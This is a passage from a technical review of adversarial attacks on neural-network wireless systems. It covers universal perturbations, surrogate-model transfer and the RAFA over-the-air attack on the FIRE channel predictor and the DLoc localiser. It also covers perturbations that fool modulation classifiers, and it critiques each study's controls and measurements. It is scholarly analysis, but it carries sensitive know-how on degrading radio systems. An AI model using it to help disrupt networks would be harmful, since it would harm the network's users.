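In the linear example the gradient is the same for every input, so one perturbation works on all of them. In a neural network each input has its own gradient, and a universal perturbation has to be a compromise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a single δ within the size limit for which

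P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − p,

where x is a randomly drawn input and p is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of examples. Whenever the current δ fails to change an example's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra push that would, adds it to δ and projects the sum back inside the limit. It repeats this until δ fools enough of the examples. Perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network.

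Sadeghi and Larsson found a faster method for radio signals. They calculate the gradient for each of a set of signals, scale all the gradients to the same length and stack them in a matrix. The matrix's first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation among them, becomes the perturbation. With 50 signals, this method took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the earlier algorithm, and it fooled the modulation classifier more often. At a PSR of −10 dB, the classifier's accuracy fell by half.

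Liu and colleagues maximise the average loss over many examples. Their RAFA attack also averages over random delays and phases so that the perturbation still works after transmission. Some attacks train a second neural network to generate perturbations.

A universal perturbation tends to push signals towards a few labels. In the linear example, a perturbation that raises the score causes BPSK signals to be labelled QPSK but leaves real QPSK signals correctly labelled. Ma and colleagues found the same effect with ten transmitters. As the perturbation's power rose, the success rate levelled off at 90%, because the model attributed every packet to one device and was right about the tenth that came from it. Sandler and colleagues' universal perturbations also pushed signals towards a few modulations, so they were poor at producing a label of the attacker's choice.

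### Transfer from a surrogate model

All these methods need gradients, which an attacker without the target's weights has to compute on a surrogate model. The resulting perturbation transfers to the target when the two models have learned similar boundaries between labels, so that a signal pushed across the surrogate's boundary also crosses the target's.

How often a perturbation computed for one model fools another depends on the pair of models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for the image network VGG-19 that fooled it on 77.8% of images and fooled five other networks on 54% to 74%. Their perturbation for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 84% of images and the others on 45% to 51%.

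In radio, Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on a fully connected surrogate network and used it against a convolutional network with a quite different structure. It was almost as effective as a perturbation computed on the target. But they don't mention separate training data for the surrogate, so both models may have learned the same quirks of RadioML 2016.10A. Liu and colleagues trained their surrogate on a different dataset from the same laboratory and gave it four fewer layers than the target. In a trace-driven simulation, the transferred attack lowered the quality of a channel-prediction model's output by 5.7 dB, only 0.5 dB less than the white-box attack did.

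Ma and colleagues tested every pairing of six networks and concluded that perturbations transfer more easily between similar designs. Their results only partly support this. Perturbations transferred almost fully between the two families of recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step. But perturbations computed on one convolutional network fooled a slightly smaller version of it on only 57.4% of packets, while those computed on a recurrent network fooled the larger convolutional network on 86.8%. The paper doesn't give the perturbation power used for each pair, and differences in power may explain some of this variation. In a harder test, the surrogate and the target had different designs and were trained on signals from different groups of ten devices. The attack still caused errors on 81.7% of packets in the best case reported, although the same type of receiver had recorded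 both groups.

### Measures of size

A limit on the largest element, a limit on energy, the PSR and the *perturbation-to-noise ratio* (PNR) describe different properties of a perturbation. The PNR is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson, who proposed it along with the PSR, give the relation in decibels:

PNR = PSR + SNR.

A signal of 1,024 I/Q pairs with an average power, I² + Q², of 1 has a total energy of 1,024. If a perturbation changes all 2,048 numbers by 0.05, its energy is 2,048 × 0.05² = 5.12, which converts to ‖δ‖₂ = √5.12 = 2.26 and a PSR of 5.12/1,024 = 0.005, or −23 dB.

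| Perturbation | Largest element | ‖δ‖₂ | PSR | PNR at an SNR of 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number changed by 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.26 | −23 dB | −13 dB |
| The same energy in only 20 numbers | 0.51 | 2.26 | −23 dB | −13 dB |
| ‖δ‖₂ = 8, spread evenly | 0.18 | 8 | −12 dB | −2 dB |

The perturbation in the top row has a twentieth of the noise power at an SNR of 10 dB but five times the noise power at 30 dB, so whether the noise masks it depends on the link's SNR.

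Limiting a perturbation's largest element sets only an upper bound on its power. Liu and colleagues set their limit as a percentage of the average amplitude of the clean channel estimates. At a limit of 50%, the perturbation had 12.0% of the user's signal power in the attack on the channel-prediction model and 51.8% in the attack on a positioning model, a difference of more than 6 dB. For the channel-prediction model, the power was lower at a limit of 50% than at 40%, which they attribute to the search producing a shape with taller peaks.

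A fixed energy limit allows a stronger perturbation, relative to the signal, when the input is shorter. Sandler and colleagues show a universal perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ limited to 8 on windows of 1,024 pairs. If the signal's average power is 1, this limit means a PSR of at most −12 dB. On RadioML 2016.10A's windows of 128 pairs, the same limit would allow a PSR of up to −3 dB, which is a perturbation with half the signal's power.

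Even two PSRs may not be comparable. Ma and colleagues add their perturbation to a processed spectrogram and calculate the PSR there, so −30 dB in their results doesn't mean a transmitted perturbation could succeed at a thousandth of the signal's power. Any error in the SNR also makes the PNR wrong. Sadeghi and Larsson report that perturbations about as strong as the noise could cause 100% misclassification on RadioML 2016.10A, whose SNR labels are wrong. If they relied on those labels, then in a window labelled 10 dB, a perturbation listed as equal to the noise actually had ten times the noise power.

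### Controls for an attack experiment

The noise test that distinguishes a crafted signal from jamming requires Gaussian noise with the same power at the receiver as the crafted signal. Giving both the same limit on their largest element isn't enough, because a perturbation with every element at +ε or −ε has power ε² per element, while noise drawn uniformly between those values has ε²/3, which is 4.8 dB less.

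Liu and colleagues limited the largest element of their attack, RAFA, and of their Gaussian noise baseline to the same value, but did not report that the two had equal power. Over the air, RAFA lowered channel prediction quality by 4.1 dB on average and the noise lowered it by 2.1 dB, so a difference in power might explain part of the gap. An ordinary universal perturbation under the same limit did about as little damage as the noise, which suggests that the shape of RAFA's signal mattered. A comparison at equal power would have been better evidence.

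A shuffled perturbation is a stricter control. The experimenter puts the crafted signal's values in random order, which preserves its power and peaks but destroys its pattern over time. In Sandler and colleagues' tests, both in software and over the air, the shuffled signal had as little effect as plain noise. Shuffling also spreads energy across the band, so a receiver's filter may remove more of the shuffled signal than of the original. In over-the-air tests, the experimenter should match the power of the two signals after the filter.

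The experimenter must also check that the legitimate receiver still decodes the message. Sadeghi and Larsson compared their attack with Gaussian noise of equal power but did not test decoding. RadioML does not include the transmitted bits, so Sandler and colleagues generated a second dataset with known messages and 16 modulations. In over-the-air tests with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with equally strong noise.

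That comparison is with noise rather than a clean link, and even a small rise in bit errors can ruin a packet. A rise of one percentage point would add an average of ten errors to a 1,000-bit packet. Error correction might repair them, but Sandler and colleagues measured raw bit errors with a simple simulated receiver. Comparing the share of packets that arrive intact with and without the crafted signal would test more directly whether communication continues.

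## What propagation and unsynchronised clocks do to a crafted signal

A remote attacker's perturbation has to survive the radio channel, differences in clock rate and the receiver's own processing. The attacker usually can't know the legitimate signal that the perturbation will combine with, and may have fewer antennas than the receiver.

### What arrives at the receiver

Suppose an attacker wants to corrupt the CSI that an access point estimates from a laptop's preamble, an attack called *pilot contamination*. The preamble is public, so the attacker can multiply the perturbation by the preamble's known values in advance, and the access point will cancel them when it divides by the same values. If nothing else changed the signal, the estimate on subcarrier i would become Hᵢ + vᵢ, where Hᵢ is the laptop's channel and vᵢ is the perturbation.

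But the attacker's signal takes its own path to the access point, and that path multiplies vᵢ by a complex number hᵢ. Because of reflections, the size and angle of hᵢ differ from one subcarrier to the next. The perturbation can arrive strong on some subcarriers, nearly vanish on others, and have the wrong phase on most.

A timing error adds a phase shift that grows with frequency. If the perturbation arrives late by Δt, its value on a subcarrier of frequency fᵢ rotates by fᵢΔt turns. A delay of 100 ns, the time light takes to travel 30 m, adds 20 MHz × 100 ns = 2 full turns between the lowest and highest subcarriers of a 20 MHz channel. If the attacker planned for every subcarrier to change a linear score by the same amount in the same direction, this delay spreads the phases of those contributions around the full circle, and they cancel.

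The carrier frequency offset rotates the whole perturbation. If the attacker's and the laptop's oscillators differ by one part in a million at 5 GHz, the offset is 5 kHz, and the phase between the two signals makes a full turn every 0.2 ms. A preamble symbol on a 20 MHz channel with 64 subcarriers lasts 3.2 microseconds, and the phase turns by only about 6° in that time. The perturbation therefore keeps its shape within one preamble, but its angle relative to the laptop's signal is unpredictable from packet to packet. Against a linear classifier, a perturbation designed for one angle would push the score towards the right label as often as towards the wrong one.

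The number of receiving antennas also limits the attacker. An access point with four antennas makes four channel estimates on each subcarrier, but a single-antenna attacker can choose only one number, vᵢ. The channels from the attacker to the four antennas determine how that number appears at each one. If those channels are roughly random, the rule Fawzi and colleagues found for attacks confined to some dimensions suggests that the attacker needs √4 = 2 times the amplitude needed by an attacker who could set each estimate separately. Against 16 antennas, it would need four times the amplitude, or 16 times the power.

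### Measuring the attacker's channel

Two simulation studies of modulation classifiers suggest that the attacker needs to know its channel to the receiver. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found that attacks failed when the attacker ignored the channel, and that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver did not mislead another. Kim and colleagues assumed that the perturbation arrived perfectly synchronised with the legitimate signal.

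Sinha and Soysal's *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust* compares an attacker who knows the exact channel at each moment with one who knows only its statistics and has to guess its distance from the receiver. The second attacker guessed 10 units and transmitted at 4 dB on the simulation's power scale. When the true distance was 100 units, the perturbation would have needed 30 dB to arrive with the same power as the noise, so it was 26 dB (about 400 times) too weak and the attack failed. When the true distance was 1 unit, −24 dB would have been enough, so the attacker transmitted 28 dB more than it needed and was easier to detect.

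An attacker can avoid guessing the channel by using *channel reciprocity*. Radio waves take the same paths in both directions between two antennas, so on the same frequency the channel from the access point to the attacker equals the channel from the attacker to the access point, apart from differences in hardware. Liu and colleagues use this in RAFA. The attacker listens to the access point's regular beacons, estimates the channel from them and applies the estimate to its own transmissions. It also has to correct for the access point's higher transmit power, which it can look up in regulatory filings.

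The estimate is valid only for the channel's *coherence time*, the period over which the channel stays roughly constant. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) calculates a coherence time of about 20 ms for 5 GHz Wi-Fi when people move at 1.5 m/s, which is the time a person takes to move 3 cm, or half a wavelength. For a 2 GHz cellular link, *FIRE* (Liu, Singh and colleagues) gives 50 ms for a pedestrian outdoors and 2.5 ms for a phone in a moving vehicle.

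These times also suggest that the two simulations are too harsh on the attacker in one respect. Both multiply each of a window's 128 samples by its own fading value, and these values appear to be independent. At a million samples per second, a window lasts 0.128 ms, far less than the coherence time, so a real channel would hardly change within it and would probably distort the perturbation's shape less than the simulations do. An attacker who ignored the channel would still face an unknown phase, an unknown strength, echoes, and errors in power from misjudging the distance.

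### How RAFA averages over the offsets

RAFA combines these effects in a model of the perturbation that arrives on each subcarrier:

T(vᵢ) = vᵢ · e^(jφ) · e^(−j2πfᵢΔt) · hᵢ + gᵢ.

Here φ is the unknown angle that results from the frequency offset, Δt is the unknown delay, hᵢ is the attacker's channel, known from the beacons, and gᵢ is noise. The attacker then looks for one perturbation v that solves

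maximise E[L(M(P(H + T(v))), y)] subject to |vᵢ| ≤ ε on every subcarrier.

P is the receiver's pre-processing, M is the neural network, and y is the correct output. E is an average over many examples of the user's channel H and many random draws of φ, Δt and g. Averaging over H makes the perturbation universal, and averaging over φ and Δt removes the need for synchronised clocks.

The search starts from a random perturbation and works through the attacker's examples of CSI in batches. For each batch, it draws several sets of random offsets and applies each set to the current perturbation. It adds each version to every example, runs the sums through the pre-processing and the network, and averages the losses. It then takes one PGD step to raise that average. It repeats these steps with the same offsets before moving to the next batch. The receiver's pre-processing includes operations with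 no useful gradient, such as rounding up or picking the largest value, so RAFA replaces them with smooth approximations.

The attacker still has to transmit during the preamble. Fast enough hardware could detect the start of a packet and respond before the channel-estimation part arrives. Liu and colleagues avoid the need for such hardware by sending copies of the perturbation continuously. Any stretch of this signal one symbol long contains the whole perturbation, starting from a different point. In OFDM, this shift changes only the phases, by the factor e^(−j2πfᵢΔt) that the search has already averaged over. However, the copies also overlap the data that follow the preamble.

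The attacker in this scheme has no access to the receiver and does not know when the user transmits. It knows the receiver's pre-processing and the general type of network, and it can obtain CSI with the same distribution as the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that it could collect this data by overhearing the user. But an attacker in a different place from the access point records a different channel from the one the access point measures.

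### RAFA against FIRE

FIRE is a channel predictor for cellular base stations that use many antennas to serve several phones at once. To keep the phones' signals apart, the base station has to know the downlink channel from each of its antennas to each phone. In many networks the uplink and downlink use different frequencies (*frequency-division duplexing*, or FDD), so the base station can't measure the downlink channel itself. Phones normally measure it and report back. Liu, Singh and colleagues estimate that reports from eight phones in moving cars to a 64-antenna base station would take 54 megabits per second on a 10 MHz channel, which can carry between 2 and 70 megabits per second.

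FIRE does without the reports by predicting the downlink channel from the uplink channel, since both depend on the same walls and distances. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses the uplink CSI into a short description and whose decoder generates the downlink CSI from that description. Prediction quality is measured as an SNR, the power of the true channel divided by the power of the error. Liu, Singh and colleagues say that serving several phones at once requires an SNR of 15 to 20 dB by this measure.

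The attack experiment used Wi-Fi hardware at 5 GHz in a 10 m by 7 m laboratory. A commercial router with four antennas served as the base station and a software-defined radio as the user. The attacker used a Wi-Fi receiver and a second software-defined radio, which shared one antenna. Liu and colleagues rebuilt FIRE with more layers than the original and trained it on 10,000 measurements from the same laboratory. The router and attacker stayed in place while the user moved among 16 positions. At each position, the attacker transmitted five rounds, each with ten seconds of RAFA's perturbation, ten seconds of an ordinary universal perturbation and ten seconds of Gaussian noise. At an offset of 5 kHz, the phase turns 50,000 times in ten seconds, so an attack that worked only at certain phase angles would not have kept working throughout.

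With the perturbation budget ε at 20% of the average channel amplitude, RAFA's signal had 4.7% of the user's power, a PSR of −13 dB. It lowered the SNR of FIRE's predictions by about 4.1 dB, so the error had 2.6 times as much power as before. In the worst tenth of cases, the SNR fell by at least 7.15 dB. Noise with the same budget, though not necessarily the same power, lowered the SNR by about 2 dB on average. The SNR loss from RAFA rose from 2.1 dB at a 15% budget to 7.4 dB at 25%.

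Without an attack, the rebuilt model had an SNR of 17.8 dB on its test data. A loss of 4.1 dB takes this below the 15 to 20 dB range, while a loss of 2 dB leaves it just inside. On a separate validation set the model reached only 15.8 dB, so even the noise would have taken it below the range. Liu and colleagues also report that spectral efficiency, the data rate per hertz of bandwidth, fell by 27% under RAFA, 14% under the ordinary universal perturbation and 13% under noise. They calculated these losses from the SNR rather than measuring them, which would have required the base station to send data to several users with the corrupted predictions.

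The paper doesn't report how many of the user's packets the router still decoded. RAFA's signal continues through the data, so the router has to decode it despite interference only 13 dB weaker than the user's signal. Slower Wi-Fi modes with simple modulations should tolerate this, but the fastest ones need a cleaner signal. The experiment therefore shows that a weak signal can degrade the predictor, but not that ordinary communication was unaffected.

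Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without knowledge of the attacker's channel, the loss in SNR shrank by 59.5%. If that applies to the 4.1 dB, about 1.6 dB remained, which is less than the loss the noise caused. Without the averaging over delays and phases, the loss shrank by only 7.5%. They attribute this small effect to FIRE's pre-processing, which divides the CSI by the value at the first antenna to remove the random phase, then removes the slope that a delay adds across the subcarriers.

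This explanation is incomplete, because the pre-processing removes only the phase that the user's and attacker's signals share. If the user's signal arrives with phase φ₁ and the attacker's with φ₂, the estimate is

e^(jφ₁)H + e^(jφ₂)hv = e^(jφ₁)[H + e^(j(φ₂ − φ₁))hv].

The division cancels the factor in front of the brackets, but the random angle φ₂ − φ₁ between the two signals remains. The task itself might be another reason. If a perturbation adds an error to the predicted channel, rotating the perturbation mostly rotates the error and leaves its size about the same. In a classifier, a rotation can move the signal back towards the right label. Synchronisation may therefore be a larger obstacle for an attack on a classifier than the FIRE result suggests.

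Liu and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the input. In a simulation with a 30% budget, an attack computed separately for each input lowered the SNR by 11.0 dB, compared with 7.8 dB for RAFA. An ordinary radio attacker can't carry out the stronger attack, so the radio system has about 3 dB of protection that an image classifier lacks when the attacker has access to the file.

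RAFA's black-box attack was almost as effective as its white-box attack, but it was also tested only in simulation. Because the surrogate model's training data came from the target's laboratory, the result applies to an attacker who can take measurements in the same room and knows roughly what is installed there.

FIRE is meant for FDD networks, where the base station transmits on one frequency and listens on another. An attacker who overhears the base station learns the channel on the downlink frequency but has to transmit on the uplink frequency. The experiment avoided this problem because Wi-Fi uses the same channel in both directions. On an FDD network, RAFA would lose its direct way of learning the attacker's channel, which contributed most of its effect.

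An FDD attacker might recover some of this knowledge. *An Overview of Enhanced Massive MIMO with Array Signal Processing Techniques* (2019) explains that each path's angle, delay and Doppler shift are the same in both directions even when the frequencies differ, so only the paths' gains remain unknown. Separating the paths is difficult on a narrow cellular channel. Liu, Singh and colleagues calculate that a distance error of half a centimetre causes a phase error of 0.3 radians, which limits the SNR of a channel estimate to roughly 10 dB. That is too inaccurate for FIRE's purpose but might be good enough for an attack, since a perturbation 0.3 radians out of phase still moves a linear score 96% as far. Liu and colleagues did not test RAFA in this setting.

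### RAFA against DLoc

DLoc locates a phone indoors from its CSI at several Wi-Fi access points. It converts each access point's CSI into a heatmap of the directions and distances the signal could have come from, and places the heatmaps on a floor plan. A neural network then combines them into one map with a peak at the phone's position. The access points' clocks are not synchronised with the phone's, so each heatmap is shifted by its own random distance towards or away from the access point. *Deep Learning based Wireless Localization for Indoor Navigation* (2020), which introduced DLoc, reports that these shifts can reach 10 to 15 m. Part of the network is trained to correct them.

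Liu and colleagues had no robot to collect position data, so they attacked DLoc in a trace-driven simulation with the recordings its developers had published. They trained the published design on a random 70% of one dataset and tested it on the rest. They drew the attacker's channels from the recorded ones and used random numbers for its timing and frequency errors. One transmit antenna had to influence 16 receiving antennas, four at each of four access points.

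With a budget of 50%, RAFA raised the median position error by 0.71 m from a baseline of 1.04 m. The error increased by more than 1 m in 30% of cases. Averaging over the offsets mattered more than it had for FIRE. Without it, the median error rose by about 0.19 m, which is 73.4% less. Liu and colleagues explain that misalignment matters more when the signal has to reach several access points. DLoc also estimates distance from phase differences across the subcarriers, and a timing error changes those differences.

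The perturbation needed 51.8% of the user's power, a PSR of about −3 dB. If an attacker transmitted it continuously, as in the FIRE experiment, the user's data would be less than 3 dB stronger than the interference, which is too little for a dense modulation such as 16-QAM. The simulation altered only the CSI, so it doesn't show whether packets would still arrive, but at this power the transmission would probably work partly as jamming. A 20% budget needed 8.6% of the user's power but had a smaller effect on the position.

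Even the stated budgets are hard to interpret. Limiting each element to 20% of the average amplitude should cap the power at 0.2² = 4% of the user's, even if every subcarrier is at the limit, but the power reported for FIRE was 4.7%. For DLoc, a 50% limit should cap it at 25%, about half the reported figure. If Liu and colleagues limited the real and imaginary parts separately, both caps would double, which would account for most of the excess. They may instead have applied the limit before the attacker's channel changed the signal. Either way, the reported power is a better guide to the attack's strength than the budget.

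The comparison with noise is also uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the increase in DLoc's median error under Gaussian noise as 2 cm, but its results section gives 8 cm for noise and 2 cm for the ordinary universal perturbation. The introduction may have used the perturbation figure by mistake. RAFA increased the error roughly nine times as much as noise did if the noise figure is 8 cm, and 35 times as much if it is 2 cm.

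Liu and colleagues describe their starting error of 1.04 m as consistent with DLoc's published results. DLoc's own paper reports a median error of 0.36 m in a simple space and about 0.65 m in a more complex one. The error rose to between 0.71 m and 1.05 m when DLoc's developers tested it on a furniture layout it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues' starting error is close to the result of the hardest of these tests, in which the developers also added a large reflector, even though Liu and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same recording. Their retrained model may be less accurate than the original, and a perturbation that works on it may work better or worse on the original.

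The random split also makes the test easy for both the model and the attacker. DLoc's robot moved at 15 cm per second and the access points took a measurement every 50 ms, so consecutive positions were less than a centimetre apart. Most test positions therefore had near-copies in the training data. The attacker computed its perturbation from 128 of those training examples and tested it on about 500 other examples from the same recording. This is evidence that a perturbation can work across many positions in one room, but not that it would still work after somebody rearranged the furniture. DLoc itself might not work in a different building. *FedWiLoc* (2025), which presents a competing system, describes DLoc as effective within a single environment but says it lacks generalisation.

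### Computing time in a changing channel

RAFA computes its perturbation for a particular attacker's channel and must recompute it when that channel changes. On a modest graphics card, Liu and colleagues took an average of 13 seconds to compute a perturbation against FIRE, and they report roughly 30 seconds for the main experiment's settings. At a coherence time of 20 ms, even 13 seconds spans 650 coherence times. FIRE takes about 3 ms to make a prediction on an ordinary processor.

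The laboratory test didn't expose this weakness because neither the attacker nor the router moved. The user's movements changed H, which the attacker didn't need to know, but had little effect on the channel between the attacker and the router. In a busy office, people would change that channel before the computer finished its calculation. The old estimate might still be partly right, since reflections from fixed walls would stay the same and the 20 ms figure is an estimate for a channel dominated by movement. If the old estimate became useless, RAFA would probably have no advantage over noise, judging by the result when the channel was removed from the method.

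Faster hardware would help, but getting from 13 seconds to 20 ms probably needs a different method. The attack that Sinha and Soysal simulated computes a universal perturbation once, without a channel, and then corrects it for each new channel with a simple multiplication. This works well against a receiver with one antenna, but with four antennas the attacker has to compromise, because a single transmitted value can't correct four different channels at once. An attacker could also train a second network in advance to generate perturbations from recent CSI. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues update their perturbations within the coherence time this way, although their attacker controls the router that sends the preamble.

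### Earlier attacks with real radios

Liu and colleagues call RAFA, which appeared in April 2023, the first hardware-implemented attack platform against machine-learning-based wireless systems. Taken literally, this is too broad, because Sandler and colleagues had published over-the-air perturbations between software-defined radios in 2022. However, those tests used a cable to synchronise the radios' clocks, which removed one of the main obstacles that RAFA was built to overcome.

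The paper also makes a narrower claim, that it is the first hardware demonstration to allow explicitly for both the attacker's channel and unsynchronised transmission. The comparison with Sandler and colleagues does not contradict it. But the hardware evidence covers only the white-box attack on FIRE, in one laboratory with a stationary attacker and router. The attack on DLoc was entirely simulated, although the introduction presents RAFA as implemented on a software-defined radio against both systems.

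## Attacks on modulation recognition and transmitter identification

Modulation classification is usually a step toward another task. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) divides interception into four steps: tuning to a frequency, detecting a signal there, extracting its features, and using those features to recover the bits. Modulation is one of these features, and an interceptor who gets it wrong is unlikely to recover even the encrypted bits. A *reactive jammer*, which stays silent until it detects a signal it wants to disrupt, can use the same kind of classifier to pick its targets. A spectrum monitor can use one to check what is being sent in a band.

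A wrong label harms some of these users more than others. A reactive jammer has to decide while the packet is still in the air, so one error may let the packet through. An interceptor with a recording can try several demodulators and keep whichever gives sensible output. Hameed and colleagues consider eight modulations, which a computer could try quickly, so misleading the classifier may only delay the interceptor.

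### Perturbations added in software

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson halved a classifier's accuracy with a universal perturbation that they applied digitally. They also tested whether the attacker has to know where each of the classifier's windows begins. They shifted a perturbation from their surrogate model by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the start, and it did nearly as much damage as before. An attacker who repeats such a perturbation continuously would not have to match the classifier's timing. But in this test they did not rotate the perturbation's phase or pass it through a simulated channel.

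Flowers and colleagues measured the attack's advantage over noise on the same dataset, using a single step of the sign method with full knowledge of the network. At a PSR of −10 dB, their digital attack pushed accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to lower accuracy as far. For an input of 256 numbers, the linear model predicts an advantage of 24 dB. A single gradient step does not find the best perturbation, which may explain part of the 16 dB gap. Strong noise also makes a signal unlike the training data, so it can cause errors without being aligned with the gradient.

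Flowers and colleagues trained three versions of a neural-network classifier on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The 512-sample version was the most accurate without an attack but the least accurate once the PSR rose above −15 dB. This fits the linear model, in which an aligned perturbation of fixed amplitude moves the score in proportion to the number of samples.

The modulation also affects how easily the label changes. In individual examples, changing the label took a PSR of only about −30 dB for a 16-QAM signal, but about −15 dB for a BPSK signal. The perturbed BPSK signal was mislabeled as another modulation that carries data as points in the I/Q plane, never as a frequency modulation. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label will probably find some pairs of modulations much harder than others.

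### The attacker's channel

Kim and colleagues simulated a perturbation that crosses a fading channel before reaching the classifier. They used the same dataset and network as Sadeghi and Larsson, at an SNR of 10 dB. If the attacker transmits δⱼ at sample j, the receiver gets hⱼδⱼ, where hⱼ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. An attack that ignored hⱼ had almost no effect at low power.

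Dividing the perturbation by the channel preserves its shape at the receiver, but this attack performed poorly. The attacker transmits dⱼ/hⱼ, where dⱼ is the perturbation intended at the receiver and hⱼ is the channel, so the channel cancels and dⱼ arrives exactly. However, this uses most of the attacker's limited power on the samples where the channel is weakest. Kim and colleagues got better results by multiplying dⱼ by the channel's complex conjugate, hⱼ\*, which has the same magnitude as hⱼ but the opposite angle. The perturbation then arrives as |hⱼ|²dⱼ, with the right phase at every sample and the most weight where the channel is strongest.

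Suppose two samples matter equally to a linear score, and the channel has an amplitude of 1 at one and 0.1 at the other. With a total energy of 1, an attacker who divides the perturbation by the channel amplitudes transmits 0.0995 and 0.995. Both arrive as 0.0995, and the score moves by about 0.2. An attacker who multiplies instead transmits 0.995 and 0.0995, which arrive as 0.995 and 0.00995, and the score moves by about 1.0. The second attack moves the score five times as far with the same energy, even though its perturbation arrives distorted.

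In these simulations, knowing the exact channel helped the attacker more than knowing the current signal. A universal perturbation computed from 40 recorded signals and the exact channel outperformed attacks computed from the current signal and only the channel's statistics.

Transfer between models was weaker than in Sadeghi and Larsson's digital test. When the attacker knew neither the current signal nor the exact channel, a surrogate with the target's design but different training data still worked about as well as the target's own weights. A surrogate with one extra hidden layer worked less well, and at high power its perturbation was only about as effective as one that ignored the channel. The small loss from using a surrogate in the digital test may therefore understate the loss for a remote attacker, who lacks several kinds of information at once.

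Kim and colleagues also studied an authentication system with sensors in several places. A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel does not work on another receiver, but a perturbation designed for both channels could mislead both classifiers if the attacker knew the channels exactly.

None of these attacks used real radios. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also uses a simulated channel, despite its name. Flowers and colleagues also use "over-the-air" for simulations that include noise and receiver errors.

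### Attackers with several antennas

How much extra antennas help an attacker depends on how the attacker uses them. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) reports another simulation, in which several uncoordinated attackers with one antenna each shared a fixed total power. Together they lowered the classifier's accuracy no further than one attacker did alone. A single attacker who split the power between two antennas in proportion to their channel strengths also gained almost nothing.

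A third method, in which the attacker sent each sample from whichever antenna had the strongest channel at that moment, worked much better. Adding antennas increased the damage, especially at low power. A real channel changes too slowly for this constant switching to help, so the attacker could use the best antenna for the whole window.

The weak result for proportional sharing may come from how the algorithm divides the power budget. Its weights apply to amplitude and sum to 1, so two equally good antennas each transmit at half amplitude, which is a quarter of the allowed power. Together they use only half the budget. If the two signals arrive in phase, their amplitudes add up to that of one antenna at full power, which would explain why the second antenna brought no improvement.

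An attacker who spread the whole power budget across both antennas, with the phases aligned, would double the average power at the receiver. Switching to the stronger of the two antennas multiplies it by only 1.5 under Rayleigh fading, the standard statistical model for a path with many reflections. The simulation therefore probably understates what an attacker with several antennas could do if it knows its channels.

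### Misleading the classifier without losing the message

Flowers and colleagues simulated a sender that adds the perturbation to its own signal. They measured the intended receiver's bit errors as well as the classifier's mistakes. Their receiver was perfectly synchronised but had no error correction.

Whether the message survives depends largely on how close together the modulation's points lie. If the signal has an average power of 1, each BPSK point is 1 unit from the boundary beyond which the receiver would choose the other symbol. The distance is 0.71 for QPSK, 0.38 for 8PSK, 0.32 for 16-QAM and 0.15 for 64-QAM. A perturbation with a PSR of −8 dB has a typical amplitude of 0.40, which is too small to move a BPSK or QPSK point across a boundary but large enough to do so in the denser modulations. This is only a rough guide, because the receiver's filter combines several samples into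 each point.

In simulation, a perturbation with a PSR of −4 dB reduced the classifier's accuracy on BPSK to about 0% at SNRs above 15 dB, without noticeably increasing bit errors. At an SNR of 10 dB, the sender had to transmit about 4 dB more power to keep its original bit error rate under the same attack, or about 2 dB more if it lowered the PSR to −8 dB. QPSK needed about 4 dB more to bring the classifier's accuracy below 20%. With 8PSK and 16-QAM, a PSR of −8 dB caused bit errors even without noise. At −4 dB, the receiver got about 16% of the 16-QAM bits wrong. Flowers and colleagues concluded that the attack would often harm the receiver more than the eavesdropper.

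Noise can help the eavesdropper by masking the perturbation. With a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper that received a BPSK signal clearly misclassified it nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB classified it correctly 20% of the time. Flowers and colleagues therefore suggest that a sender far from the eavesdropper may do better to reduce its power or aim its beam elsewhere.

Small timing and frequency errors also weakened perturbations designed for a particular signal. At a PSR of −12 dB, the classifier's accuracy rose by 20% when its windows began four samples later than the sender assumed. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sample rate, which rotates the signal by 46° over a 128-sample window, raised accuracy by about 10%. The sender can't prevent these errors because the eavesdropper chooses where to cut its windows and has to estimate the signal's centre frequency. A universal perturbation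 like Sadeghi and Larsson's avoids the timing problem.

Filtering may partly explain the message's resilience. The simulated signals had eight samples per symbol, so they filled only about 17% of the sampled band. The intended receiver filtered out the rest of the band, but the classifier used unfiltered samples. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly over the band, the receiver's filter would remove 83% of it, a reduction of 7.7 dB. An eavesdropper could get the same protection by filtering out everything outside the signal's band.

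*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) limits the perturbation in both time and frequency. A perturbation kept inside the signal's own band can pass through the eavesdropper's filter, but it also passes through the intended receiver's filter. Making the perturbation harder for the eavesdropper to remove is therefore likely to cause more bit errors at the intended receiver.

### Adding error correction

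Hameed and colleagues simulated a sender that transmits three bits for every two bits of data so that the receiver can correct errors. The sender uses PGD to compute a perturbation for each window, without knowing the noise that will reach the interceptor. The interceptor knows its SNR and has a classifier trained for that noise level. The channel adds noise but no fading.

With a PSR of −11.5 dB, the interceptor's accuracy at an SNR of 20 dB fell from 87% to 33%, averaged over eight modulations. Random perturbations of the same size hardly reduced it. The results for individual modulations varied widely:

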